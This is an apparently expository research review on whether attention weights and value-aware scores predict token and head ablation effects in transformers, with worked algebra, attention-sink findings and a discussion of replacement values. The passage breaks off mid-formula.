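# Do Attention and Energy Scores Predict What Happens When Tokens Are Removed from a Transformer?

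## The question and the concepts it needs

Token attribution is the attempt to find out which parts of a text a language model's output depended on. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. While producing an answer, a transformer computes many quantities that relate one piece of the text to another, the best known of which are attention weights. One could treat these weights as a measure of importance and assume that the word with the most attention mattered most. It takes more work to remove the word, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

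Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, did both for a question about a Wikipedia paragraph. They asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, what type of animal onlookers claimed was piloting a boat, and it correctly answered that it was a monkey. They then chose 12 words from the paragraph, including "monkey", a few words that also occur in the question, and others at random. In a heat map of these words, darker shading means that a method ranked the word higher. To test the rankings, they replaced each word twice with a random word and measured how much the log-probability of the answer changed. Their own score, computed from attention weights, matched the replacement results on the top two words, with "monkey" first. Attention flow, an older method that also uses attention weights, ordered the words from the earliest in the paragraph to the latest. Both rankings came from the same run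 of the model, and someone who had only one of them, without the replacement experiment, would not know whether to trust it.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen3-1.7B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

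Within a layer, a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Only attention carries information from one position to another, which is why so many importance scores start from it. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that a layer's attention output is the sum of what its heads produce. Researchers can therefore study a single head or switch it off.

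Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that receives information, and the keys and values belong to the positions that supply it. For a receiving position $i$ and a supplying position $j$, the attention logit is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ the key and $d_k$ the number of entries in the key. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. They divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large values leave the next step with gradients too small to learn from. (Some of the literature reverses the sign of this quantity and calls it an energy.) The next step is the softmax, which turns the logits into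 attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

In a model that writes from left to right, position $i$ can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the sum includes only those positions. The weights for one query are positive and sum to one. For example, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because each weight is a share of a fixed total, a token's weight can shrink when another token's logit rises, even if the first token's key stays the same.

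The output of the head at position $i$ is a weighted sum:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. The projected value vector $v_j W_O$ is the form in which the token enters the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write heads this way because it separates the attention weight from the vector it scales. The weight sets how much of the projected value vector is added. It does not measure that vector's length or direction, so a token with half of the attention adds almost nothing if its value vector is near zero.

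### Ablations and proxy scores

An ablation removes or neutralises a part of the input or of the computation, after which the experimenter runs the model again. The ablation effect is the resulting change in a stated output quantity, such as a logit, a log-probability, the loss or the output of a layer. For a single token $i$ in a text $x$ it is a difference:

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

where $f$ is the output quantity and $x_{-i}$ is the text without the token. If $f$ is the probability of the model's answer, a positive effect means that the token supported the answer and a negative one that it stood in the way. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, make this the definition of influence itself: tokens influence a model's text if removing them would substantially affect what it generates. Removal can mean deleting a token, putting another in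 its place, or overwriting an internal activation with zero or with its average, and each of these has its own faults.

In this report, ablation means an intervention on a trained model, with no retraining afterwards. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) traces the term to Newell, who proposed removing components of a complex system to learn what each one contributes. Deep-learning researchers now mostly use it for experiments that justify a design choice, such as training a method with and without a new module. The two kinds of experiment can lead to opposite conclusions about how much a component matters. The team behind DETR, an object-detection transformer, had removed all its encoder blocks before training and lost only 3.9 points of average precision, less than with some other changes. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the encoder's attention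 to be the least sensitive of the parts they tested. When they set half of its projection weights to zero in the trained network, the localisation score fell by 39 points, the largest drop of all. Presumably a network can learn to compensate for a missing part during training, but not when the part is removed afterwards.

A proxy score is a number used to estimate how important a token or a pair of tokens is without removing anything. Attention weights are the simplest example. Other proxies trace these weights through all the layers, as in the boat example, or use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to very small changes in the input.

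The main reason to want a proxy is to save computation. One run of the model, a forward pass, yields the attention weights for every token, whereas single-token ablation needs a further pass for each token. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, measuring the replacement effects of every token in a prompt took 4.4 seconds on Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds on a Llama model with three billion parameters, while computing their score from the attention weights took about 1.3 milliseconds. Their longest prompt had 307 tokens, and many documents that people give to language models are hundreds of times longer. Removing several pieces of the text at a time and fitting a simple model to the results reduces the number of passes. *ContextCite* (2024), which does this, still needs 32 ablations, so explaining a response takes 32 times as much computation as generating it, though the passes can run in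 parallel.

Some uses don't allow time even for that. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) aims to show, while a model is still reasoning about an image, which regions its words depend on. Generating text already requires computing the attention weights, so a model with 32 layers of 36 heads each provides 1,152 average weights per region with almost no extra computation. The researchers train an estimator to predict ablation effects from these weights.

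Attention also looks like an explanation. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and noted that many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of sentences. According to Kadem and Zheng's review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), visualisations of attention then became common, mostly with an unstated assumption that strong attention meant causal importance. Researchers only later began to test this assumption by intervening.

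### Tokens, edges and pairs

A proxy score may belong to a token, to a connection between two tokens, or to two tokens taken together, and each calls for a different intervention. Removing a token takes it out of the input for every head in every layer. An attention edge is the connection through which one position draws on another in one head of one layer. To cut it, a researcher sets the attention logit to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero without changing the input words. This is called attention knockout, and *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) credits it to Geva and colleagues in 2023. *WISH* (2026) derives that the remaining weights then grow in proportion until they sum to one again. In the three-token example, cutting the edge to the token with the largest weight leaves the other two with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

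Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used knockouts on Laya, a model that chooses among answer options, each with a short name and a one-sentence description. They moved every name onto another option's description and counted how often the model followed the name rather than the description. Their own fine-tuned version did so on 66.9% of 320 questions. They then cut the edges from the position where the model scores each option to the words of that option's name, in every head of layers 14 to 17 out of 28. The rate fell to 16.2%, while accuracy on the original questions stayed at about 90%. The names stayed in the input and other positions could still use them, so the result shows the effect of cutting one route through the network, not of deleting the names.

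Joint removal takes out two tokens together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, illustrate the need for it with a film review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give "never" and "fails" positive sentiment separately and miss that the two words do their work as a double negative. If $\Delta_{ij}$ is the effect of removing both tokens, then

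$$\Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j$$

measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the single ones. It is easy to mistake the attention weight between "never" and "fails" for an estimate of this quantity, since both are numbers attached to a pair of words. But the weight describes one edge in one head, and cutting that edge leaves both words in the sentence, where other heads can still combine them.

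Proxies are even more attractive for pairs and edges than for tokens, because pairs and edges are far more numerous. The boat prompt has 207 tokens and therefore 21,321 pairs. An average input to Laya has 101 tokens and roughly four million edges.

### Comparing two rankings

Most studies compare a proxy with ablation effects by means of the Spearman correlation. They rank the tokens once by score and once by effect, and compute

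$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of token $i$. (If some values tie, the ordinary correlation between the ranks takes the place of this formula.) Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated ones give 0 on average. On the boat question the score of Jin and colleagues reached 0.70, which was typical of that set of prompts. With 12 words this means that a word's two ranks differed by between two and three places, where a random order would put them about five places apart. Twelve is a small number, though. The correlation of a random order of 12 words has a standard deviation of 0.30, so a value from a single prompt means little, and researchers average over many.

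A high value means that tokens with higher scores tend to have larger effects, but the token that matters most may still have a low score. Suppose the answer to a question depends on one word out of 12, and the other 11 have tiny but distinct effects. If a score ranks the crucial word last and the others in perfect order, the value is 0.54. If it ranks the crucial word first and the others at random, the value averages only 0.23, even though this ranking is more useful for finding where the answer came from. A high value also doesn't show that a token with twice the score has twice the effect, because the formula uses only ranks.

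Low values are ambiguous too. The score may be bad, or the measured effects may be too noisy for any score to match, especially if most of them are close to zero. But a strongly negative value means that the score orders the tokens backwards, so a user could reverse it.

### What has to be specified

Whether proxy scores agree with ablation effects can depend on the score, the kind of removal, the output and the set of tokens. The question has an answer only when all four are specified.

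A token has hundreds of attention weights, one for each head in each layer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show how these can differ, using a paragraph about an American football game and a question about one kicker's shortest field goal. One head of the model Phi-3.5-mini put high weights on the three distances that the answer mentions, while two others put high weights on apparently unrelated words. Averaging over heads can hide the useful ones. How well attention agrees with the results of interventions also depends on whether layers or heads are ranked. Khan and colleagues found a Spearman correlation between the two of 0.73 across layers and 0.01 across heads.

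Masking a token and deleting it can have somewhat different effects. *Beyond Correlation* (2026) measured how sensitive the response of a vision-language model was to each image token, first by masking the token in place and then by deleting it. The two sets of measurements agreed closely, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.82, but a score that matched one set perfectly would still be somewhat wrong about the other.

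The correlation also depends heavily on whether the change in output is measured by size alone or with its sign. Jin and colleagues mainly used the absolute change that a replacement caused, and its correlation with their score ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across nine sets of prompts. When the sign was kept, so that words that helped the answer ranked above words that hurt it, the correlation was only 0.29 to 0.47.

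The set of tokens is the easiest of these choices to overlook. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based proxy, on every token of ten sample responses. The correlation with ablation effects was lower than in the main analysis, and the researchers suspect this is because most tokens have low scores, so noise affects their order more. The 12 words in the boat example were a favourable selection. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples contain a higher proportion of relevant words than the full prompts, and a score that can distinguish "monkey" from filler may look more accurate on such a list than on all 207 tokens.

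## What the algebra of one attention layer says about removing a token

The attention weights and value vectors from one forward pass are enough to calculate how removing a token affects a single attention head's output. The calculation also shows when ranking tokens by attention weight gives the same order as ranking them by the effect of their removal.

### Masking and zeroing

Take one head and one receiving position. Let $a_j$ be the attention weight of token $j$, $v_j$ its projected value vector, and $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$ the head's output. Masking token $j$ means cutting its attention edge with a knockout, which makes the other weights grow by a factor of $1/(1-a_j)$. The output becomes

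$$o_{-j} = \frac{o - a_j v_j}{1 - a_j}$$

Subtracting the original output gives the change:

$$o_{-j} - o = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

This vector is the new output minus the old one, so its sign is the reverse of the ablation effect $\Delta_j$. *CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula for the vector's length, and *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) gives the version that includes its direction. Both papers use the formula to choose which stored tokens a model can discard. The formula requires $a_j < 1$, because a head that puts all its attention on one token has nothing left to average once that token is removed.

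The first factor grows quickly with attention. It is 0.11 for a weight of 0.1, 1 for a weight of 0.5 and 9 for a weight of 0.9. But a token with a large weight also pulls the output towards its own value vector, which makes the second factor smaller. Since $o = a_j v_j + (1-a_j)\,o_{-j}$, the same change can take a simpler form:

$$o_{-j} - o = a_j\,(o_{-j} - v_j)$$

Here $o_{-j}$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. Masking token $j$ therefore has the same result as keeping its weight and replacing its value vector with $o_{-j}$. If its value vector already equals $o_{-j}$, masking the token does not change the output, however much attention it receives.

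The alternative is to set the token's value vector to zero and leave all the attention weights unchanged. The output then loses exactly what the token added to the sum, so it changes by $-a_j v_j$. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposed a method of this kind, called Value Zeroing, instead of removing the token from the layer's input, because removal also changes queries and keys and so alters the attention pattern being studied. Zeroing avoids this problem, but the tokens that still contribute have a total weight of only $1 - a_j$ instead of the usual 1.

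Masking a token changes the layer's output by the token's attention weight times the distance between its value vector and the average of the other tokens' value vectors. Zeroing the token's value vector instead changes the output by the attention weight times the length of that vector.

### A head with three tokens

Suppose a head reads three tokens, A, B and C, whose values are single numbers. Its output is the sum of these values weighted by attention, $0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-5) = 1$.

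| Token | Attention weight | Value | Change when masked | Change when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | -0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | -0.857 | -0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | -5 | +0.667 | +0.5 |

Token A receives most of the attention, but masking it has no effect. The weights of B and C become 0.75 and 0.25, and the weighted average is still $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 5 = 1$. The tokens rank B, C, A by the size of the masking effect and A, B, C by attention, which gives a Spearman correlation of -0.5. They rank B, A, C by the effect of zeroing, and the correlation with attention is then +0.5. Whether the same attention weights look misleading or fairly informative therefore depends on how the experimenter removes a token.

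Zeroing and masking can differ even more. Adding 10 to all three values raises the output to 11 but leaves the masking effects unchanged, because they depend only on differences between values. The zeroing effects become 6.6, 3.9 and 0.5, which attention now ranks perfectly. In general, the more the value vectors have in common, the better attention will agree with zeroing, but this agreement is not evidence that attention predicts the effects of masking.

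Single-token effects also don't add up. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, prove the corresponding formula for a set of tokens $J$ with total weight $P_J$:

$$o_{-J} - o = \frac{\sum_{i \in J} a_i\,(o - v_i)}{1 - P_J}$$

Masking A and C together leaves only B and raises the output from 1 to 3. Masking A alone had no effect, and masking C alone changed the output by 0.667. A token that has no effect when removed alone can therefore still change the output once another token is gone.

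### When attention gives the right order

Let token $j$ have more attention than token $k$. Masking $j$ has the larger effect if

$$\frac{a_j/(1-a_j)}{a_k/(1-a_k)} > \frac{\lVert o - v_k \rVert}{\lVert o - v_j \rVert}$$

The left side is always greater than one. Attention orders the pair incorrectly only when the less attended token's value vector is farther from the output by a factor large enough to outweigh the difference in attention. In the example, C's value vector is three times as far from the output as B's, which is less than the left side of 3.9, so attention orders these two correctly. It misranks A because A's value vector equals the output.

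With only two tokens attention is always right, since masking either one changes the output by its weight times the distance between the two value vectors. This generalises. If every value vector is at the same distance $D$ from every other, the squared size of the masking effect is

$$\frac{D^2}{2}\left(a_j^2 + \frac{a_j^2 \sum_{i \neq j} a_i^2}{(1-a_j)^2}\right)$$

and comparing any two tokens term by term shows that the one with more attention has the larger effect. Three numbers on a line cannot all be equally far apart, which is why the example could go wrong. Vectors with a hundred or more entries can be.

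Real value vectors come fairly close to this condition, apart from that of the first token. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) examined five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. Within each head, the other value vectors had similar lengths. In LLaMA and Mistral they were also nearly perpendicular, with a median cosine of about 0.1. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and -1 for opposite ones.) In Gemma the median was about 0.4. Within a single head, attention weights should therefore rank the effects of masking tokens after the first reasonably well when the weights differ by a large factor. When the weights are similar, the ranking depends on the remaining differences between value vectors.

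Attention weights alone cannot guarantee even this much. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that a system that discards tokens using scores that ignore the values cannot afterwards estimate the resulting error from what it has kept. The proof adds the same vector to the value of every discarded token, which leaves all the scores unchanged but can make the error arbitrarily large. Xie and Alanwar also tested a version of this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by shuffling the value vectors among the discarded tokens. Over six random shuffles, the error ranged from 0.014 to 0.898, a factor of 64, while the attention weights stayed the same. Knowing the lengths of the value vectors would not solve the problem, because rotating the vectors can change their sum without changing their lengths.

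A milder form of the effect seen with shuffled values also occurs in an unmodified model. *MomentKV* (Li, Li and Lan, 2026) kept 128 of 4,096 tokens in LLaMA-3-8B, selected by accumulated attention. The discarded tokens held less than 8% of the attention on average, but removing them changed the attention output by more than 20% of its length. Their average value vector was nearly perpendicular to that of the kept tokens, so giving their weight to the kept tokens could not make up for the loss.

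### Scores that include the value vectors

If the values matter, the obvious remedy is to put them into the score. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, compare four scores, each of which uses more information than the one before:

| Score | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | $a_j$ | |
| Value-weighted attention | $a_j \lVert v_j \rVert$ | length of the value vector |
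| The same, divided by output length | $a_j \lVert v_j \rVert / \lVert o \rVert$ | scale of the output |
| Contribution weight | $\langle o, a_j v_j \rangle / \lVert o \rVert^2$ | direction of the value vector |

The second score comes from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), which argued that analyses of attention had neglected the vectors that the weights multiply. This score exactly equals the distance that zeroing a token moves a head's output, so measuring that effect requires nothing more complicated. Dividing the score by the length of the output cannot change the order of tokens within one head at one position, because they all share the same output. The division matters only when a researcher averages over positions or compares heads.

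The contribution weight is the share of the output that a token supplies, measured along the output's own direction. It has three factors:

$$c_j = a_j \cdot \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, v_j)$$

A token's contribution weight is the product of its attention weight, the relative length of its value vector and that vector's alignment with the output $o$. Like attention weights, contribution weights sum to one over all the tokens, but they can be negative. In the three-token example they are 0.6 for A, 0.9 for B and -0.5 for C, so B supplies most of the output and C subtracts from it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define $o$ either as the output of a single head or as the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Their main comparisons use the combined output, for which the weights sum to one over heads and tokens together.

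How does this score relate to removal? Zeroing a token shortens the output along its own direction by the fraction $c_j$. For masking, projecting the removal formula onto the output of a single head gives a relative change of

$$\frac{a_j - c_j}{1 - a_j}$$

The effect of masking a token therefore depends on the gap between its attention weight and its contribution weight. Token A has the second-highest contribution weight, 0.6, but masking it has no effect because its attention weight is also 0.6. Ranking the three tokens by the size of their contribution weights gives a correlation of 0.5 with the masking effects, compared with -0.5 for ranking them by attention.

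Contribution weights also leave out any part of a value vector that is perpendicular to the output. If a token's value vector is entirely perpendicular, its score is zero, although zeroing it still moves the output by $a_j \lVert v_j \rVert$. Cunningham and Muça Cirone criticise an older score, based on the distance between a token's value vector and the output, because it doesn't show whether a token reinforces or opposes the output. The objection is fair if the aim is to divide the output among the tokens, but that distance is one of the two factors in the masking formula, so a score meant to predict masking effects should keep it.

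In their removal experiments, contribution weights did best of the four scores and plain attention did worst. Those experiments set projected values to zero, and value-weighted attention already gives the exact size of the resulting change in a layer's output. The further gain from contribution weights must therefore come from how the rest of the model responds to changes in different directions, which the algebra of one layer doesn't cover.

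They also measured how well attention alone predicts the contribution weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, they sampled five million combinations of receiving position, supplying token, layer and head, and fitted the contribution weights to each factor and to products of two factors. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation each fit explains, for texts from the web collection FineWeb-Edu.

| Factors multiplied together | All tokens | First token only | Without the first token |
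|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention and relative length | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention and alignment | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length and alignment | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Attention explains 5.5% of the variation in contribution weights over all tokens, and 44.9% when the first token is excluded. The results on a set of mathematics problems were almost the same (6.0% and 45.5%). In a text of 512 tokens, the maximum length used, the first token is the supplier in only 0.4% of the pairs, so a tiny group of pairs accounts for most of attention's failure to explain the weights. For the other tokens, attention and alignment together explain 83.4% of the variation, which makes direction a more useful addition than length.

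These figures measure how well two proxy scores agree with each other, not how well either one predicts the effect of an ablation. A linear fit is also more sensitive to a few extreme values than a rank correlation is, so 0.055 doesn't mean that attention orders the tokens almost at random.

### Attention sinks

The first token behaves so differently because in most heads it is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention whatever its content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and attributed sinks to the softmax, which forces the attention weights to sum to one. When a query matches none of the earlier tokens well, the weight must still go somewhere. The first tokens are well suited to receive it because every later position can attend to them.

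Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token had an average attention weight above 0.3 in 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL. The meaning of the input has little effect on this, as the figure for LLaMA3-8B was still 91% when the input was a random sequence of tokens. Gu and colleagues also trained models of up to one billion parameters with an attention function that doesn't force the weights to sum to one, and no sinks appeared. This supports the explanation of Xiao and colleagues.

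*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how a model produces a sink. A few early feed-forward networks give certain tokens extremely large entries in the residual stream. The normalisation at the start of each later layer then turns these tokens into nearly the same vector, so their keys hardly vary from one prompt to the next. In many heads the queries point towards this nearly constant key, so the sink gets a high attention logit every time.

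A sink's value vector is small. In the five models Mudarisov and colleagues studied, it was three to ten times shorter than a typical value vector in the same head. This breaks the condition under which attention orders tokens correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but contributed only 14.2% of the output.

The masking formula predicts that the sink cannot be removed safely, even though it adds little to the head's output. If a token has a weight of 0.708 and a value vector close to zero, masking it multiplies all the other weights by 3.4, and the head's output becomes 3.4 times as long. Xiao and colleagues tested this kind of removal on a whole model. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and let it attend only to the most recent 1,024. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text,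 was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 instead, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the words themselves hardly mattered. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) also reports that a model trained with a special start token at the beginning of every text performs much worse without it.

A high attention weight on a sink is thus a good predictor of a large masking effect, but it doesn't reliably show where the model got its information. The sink matters because it takes up attention that would otherwise go to other tokens.

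Setting a token's value vector to zero separates the two roles because it leaves the attention weights in place. If a sink only absorbed attention, shrinking its value vector should make almost no difference. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, and found that perplexity rose steadily as they scaled the vector down to zero. They attribute this to the vector's direction. It had a cosine of about -0.2 with the value vectors of other tokens, which had a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. Many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens would therefore add up in a shared direction, which the sink partly cancels. Consistent with this, when they set the sink's value vector to zero in one head, the head's short output vectors moved into the range of directions that ordinary value vectors occupy.

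The rise in perplexity is good evidence that the sink's value vector has a function, but weaker evidence that this function is to oppose the other tokens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a study of models that process several media, describes the sink's contribution as a bias that the head adds to the output at every position. Removing a constant that later layers adapted to during training could also raise perplexity, whether or not it opposed the other tokens.

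*One Token Is Enough* (2026) adds an extra sink token to diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in many positions at once. Fixing the token's value vector at zero barely changed accuracy, which was 55.7% instead of 55.5% on one set of science questions and 48.8% instead of 48.9% on a test of common sense. This differs from the Llama result, presumably because these models were trained with the zero vector in place, whereas Llama lost a vector it had learned to use. The DETR experiments showed the same contrast between leaving a part out before training and removing it afterwards.

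### What happens after the head

Everything so far concerns the output of one head, or of one layer's heads added together. Most researchers who remove a token want to know what happens to the model's answer, and there are several further steps in between. Gu and colleagues write a typical layer as

$$h' = h + O + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(h + O))$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at one position, $O$ is the attention output, FFN is the feed-forward network (also called an MLP) and LN is a normalisation step. The common version of LN divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. A change in $O$ of a given size therefore has less influence where the stream is already large. If the change happens to point in the same direction as $h + O$, it only makes the vector longer, and the normalisation removes it completely. Two tokens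 with equal effects on the attention output can then have very different effects on what the feed-forward network receives. The network is nonlinear, so it may amplify one change and suppress another.

A score that takes more of these steps into account can rank tokens worse if it stops at the wrong point. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested scores on sentences in which a single word determines the correct form of a missing one, as "pictures" determines "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". In BERT, an older language model, value-weighted attention picked out these words much better than plain attention did. When it was extended to cover the residual stream and the first normalisation, the model appeared to hardly use them. Zeroing value vectors and measuring the change after the feed-forward network as well identified the words more clearly than any other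 score for individual layers. The words were a plausible standard for judging the scores, but not a causal one.

The removal formula treats the attention weights and value vectors as fixed, which is correct for masking a token in one layer but not for deleting it from the input of a multi-layer model. After deletion, the other positions receive nothing from the token in the first layer, so they have different queries, keys and values in the second, and the weights from the original run no longer apply. Masking a token only in a late layer may do little because earlier layers have already copied its information to other positions.

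Finally, the size of a change doesn't determine which answer it favours. Ignoring the final normalisation, a change $\delta$ in the residual stream directly shifts a word's logit by the dot product $\delta \cdot u$, where $u$ is the vector the model uses to compute that word's logit. A large change perpendicular to $u$ therefore leaves the logit the same, while a small change along $u$ can decide between two words that were almost tied.

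## How far an ablation can be trusted as the yardstick

Removing a part and rerunning the whole model accounts for all these later steps, so researchers judge proxy scores against ablation effects. But the measured effect also depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing part, how the rest of the network reacts, and whether the code removes the right thing. It also contains noise, which limits how well any score can agree with it. These problems arise with tokens too, though researchers have examined them mostly with attention heads.

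### What replaces the missing part

To remove an attention head, a researcher has to replace its output with another value, because the network cannot run without one. The choice of value determines what the experiment measures.

The simplest replacement value is zero, which shows what happens if the head adds nothing to the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state for a component. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs and so removes only what varies between inputs. Resample ablation uses the value from another randomly chosen input, which is realistic but may carry information about the wrong text.

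In activation patching, the experimenter chooses the other input deliberately. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a prompt with a different answer. The effect then reflects only the differences between the two prompts. A head that does the same work on both will look unimportant, even if the model needs it.

An ablation can replace an input token with a random token of the same class. Jin and colleagues replaced letters with letters and filler words with filler words, so the prompt kept its length and form. This shows how much the answer depends on which letter is present, but not how much it depends on there being a letter.

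An ablation can also replace only a head's attention weights. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, made some heads attend equally to all the tokens available to them. These heads still pass on information from the text, so the experiment tests whether their selection of tokens matters.

A small example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a component's value is 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, and the model outputs this value.

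| Replacement | Value used | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 101 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 |
| Value from a random input | 9 or 11 | 2 |
| Value from an input of the other kind | 11 instead of 9, or 9 instead of 11 | 4 |

The only information about the input that the component passes to the rest of the model is whether its value is one above or one below 10. Zero ablation has about a hundred times the effect of mean ablation because it also removes the constant 10.

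In some real models, it makes little difference whether components are set to zero or to their mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% when the heads were set to zero and by 36.3% when they were set to their means. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that the two methods agree more closely when mean activations are near zero. It applied both methods to selected units and compared the resulting drops in accuracy on grammar tests. The drops had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five models whose mean activations were almost zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero.

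The kind of replacement can also change which proxy looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) evaluated attribution methods using both values from another input and zeros as replacements. Gradient-based methods that did well with values from another input did much worse with zeros.

### Damage from the replacement itself

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's value can harm a model. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input, while spoofing inserts information that is false or conflicts with what other components provide. Suppose a head's output normally leads later layers to predict "John" as the next word. Replacing it with a value from a prompt about Paul removes this information and also steers those layers towards the wrong name. A value that never occurred in training may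 have even less predictable effects. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, found that zeroing a head occasionally made the loss jump on a few examples. They took the median over several subsets of the data to keep these examples from dominating the ranking. Spoofing is one possible cause of such jumps.

Optimal ablation tries to measure deletion alone. It fixes the component at the constant that does the least damage:

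$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f_a(x), f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's original prediction, $f_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ is the loss between the two. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. Because $a^*$ is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular one. Zeros, means and values from random inputs carry none either, but they cannot give a smaller average loss than $a^*$. For random values, the expected loss is an average over constants, so it cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. Li and Janson therefore attribute any additional loss above that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

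In the numerical example, the best constant is 10, the same as the mean, because the output depends linearly on the component. Real networks are not linear, so the two can differ. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which it should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation had 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 11.1% of the effect of zeroing. On their account, nearly nine tenths of the effect of zeroing a typical component came from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

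If this extra damage were proportional to a component's importance, it would not change the ranking. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from patching, which used the same sentence with different names. The patching ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with optimal ablation, about 0.83 with mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 with zero ablation. Patching is not ground truth either, but its prompts differ only in the names, which leaves less room for conflicting information. A proxy that perfectly reproduced the zero-ablation ranking would have a correlation of only 0.59 with the patching ranking.

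Optimal ablation also has limits. The best constant depends on the set of inputs, and the researcher has to fit a new one for each component. Li and Janson acknowledge that every possible value may convey something to later layers, so some spoofing can remain. The smallest possible damage is also not always the relevant quantity. If an engineer deletes a head from a deployed model to save computation, the model will receive zeros in place of the head's output, so zero ablation measures exactly what will happen.

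Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the different replacements on a single scale. They pair each prompt with one that has the opposite answer and define the dose of a replacement value $v$ as

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

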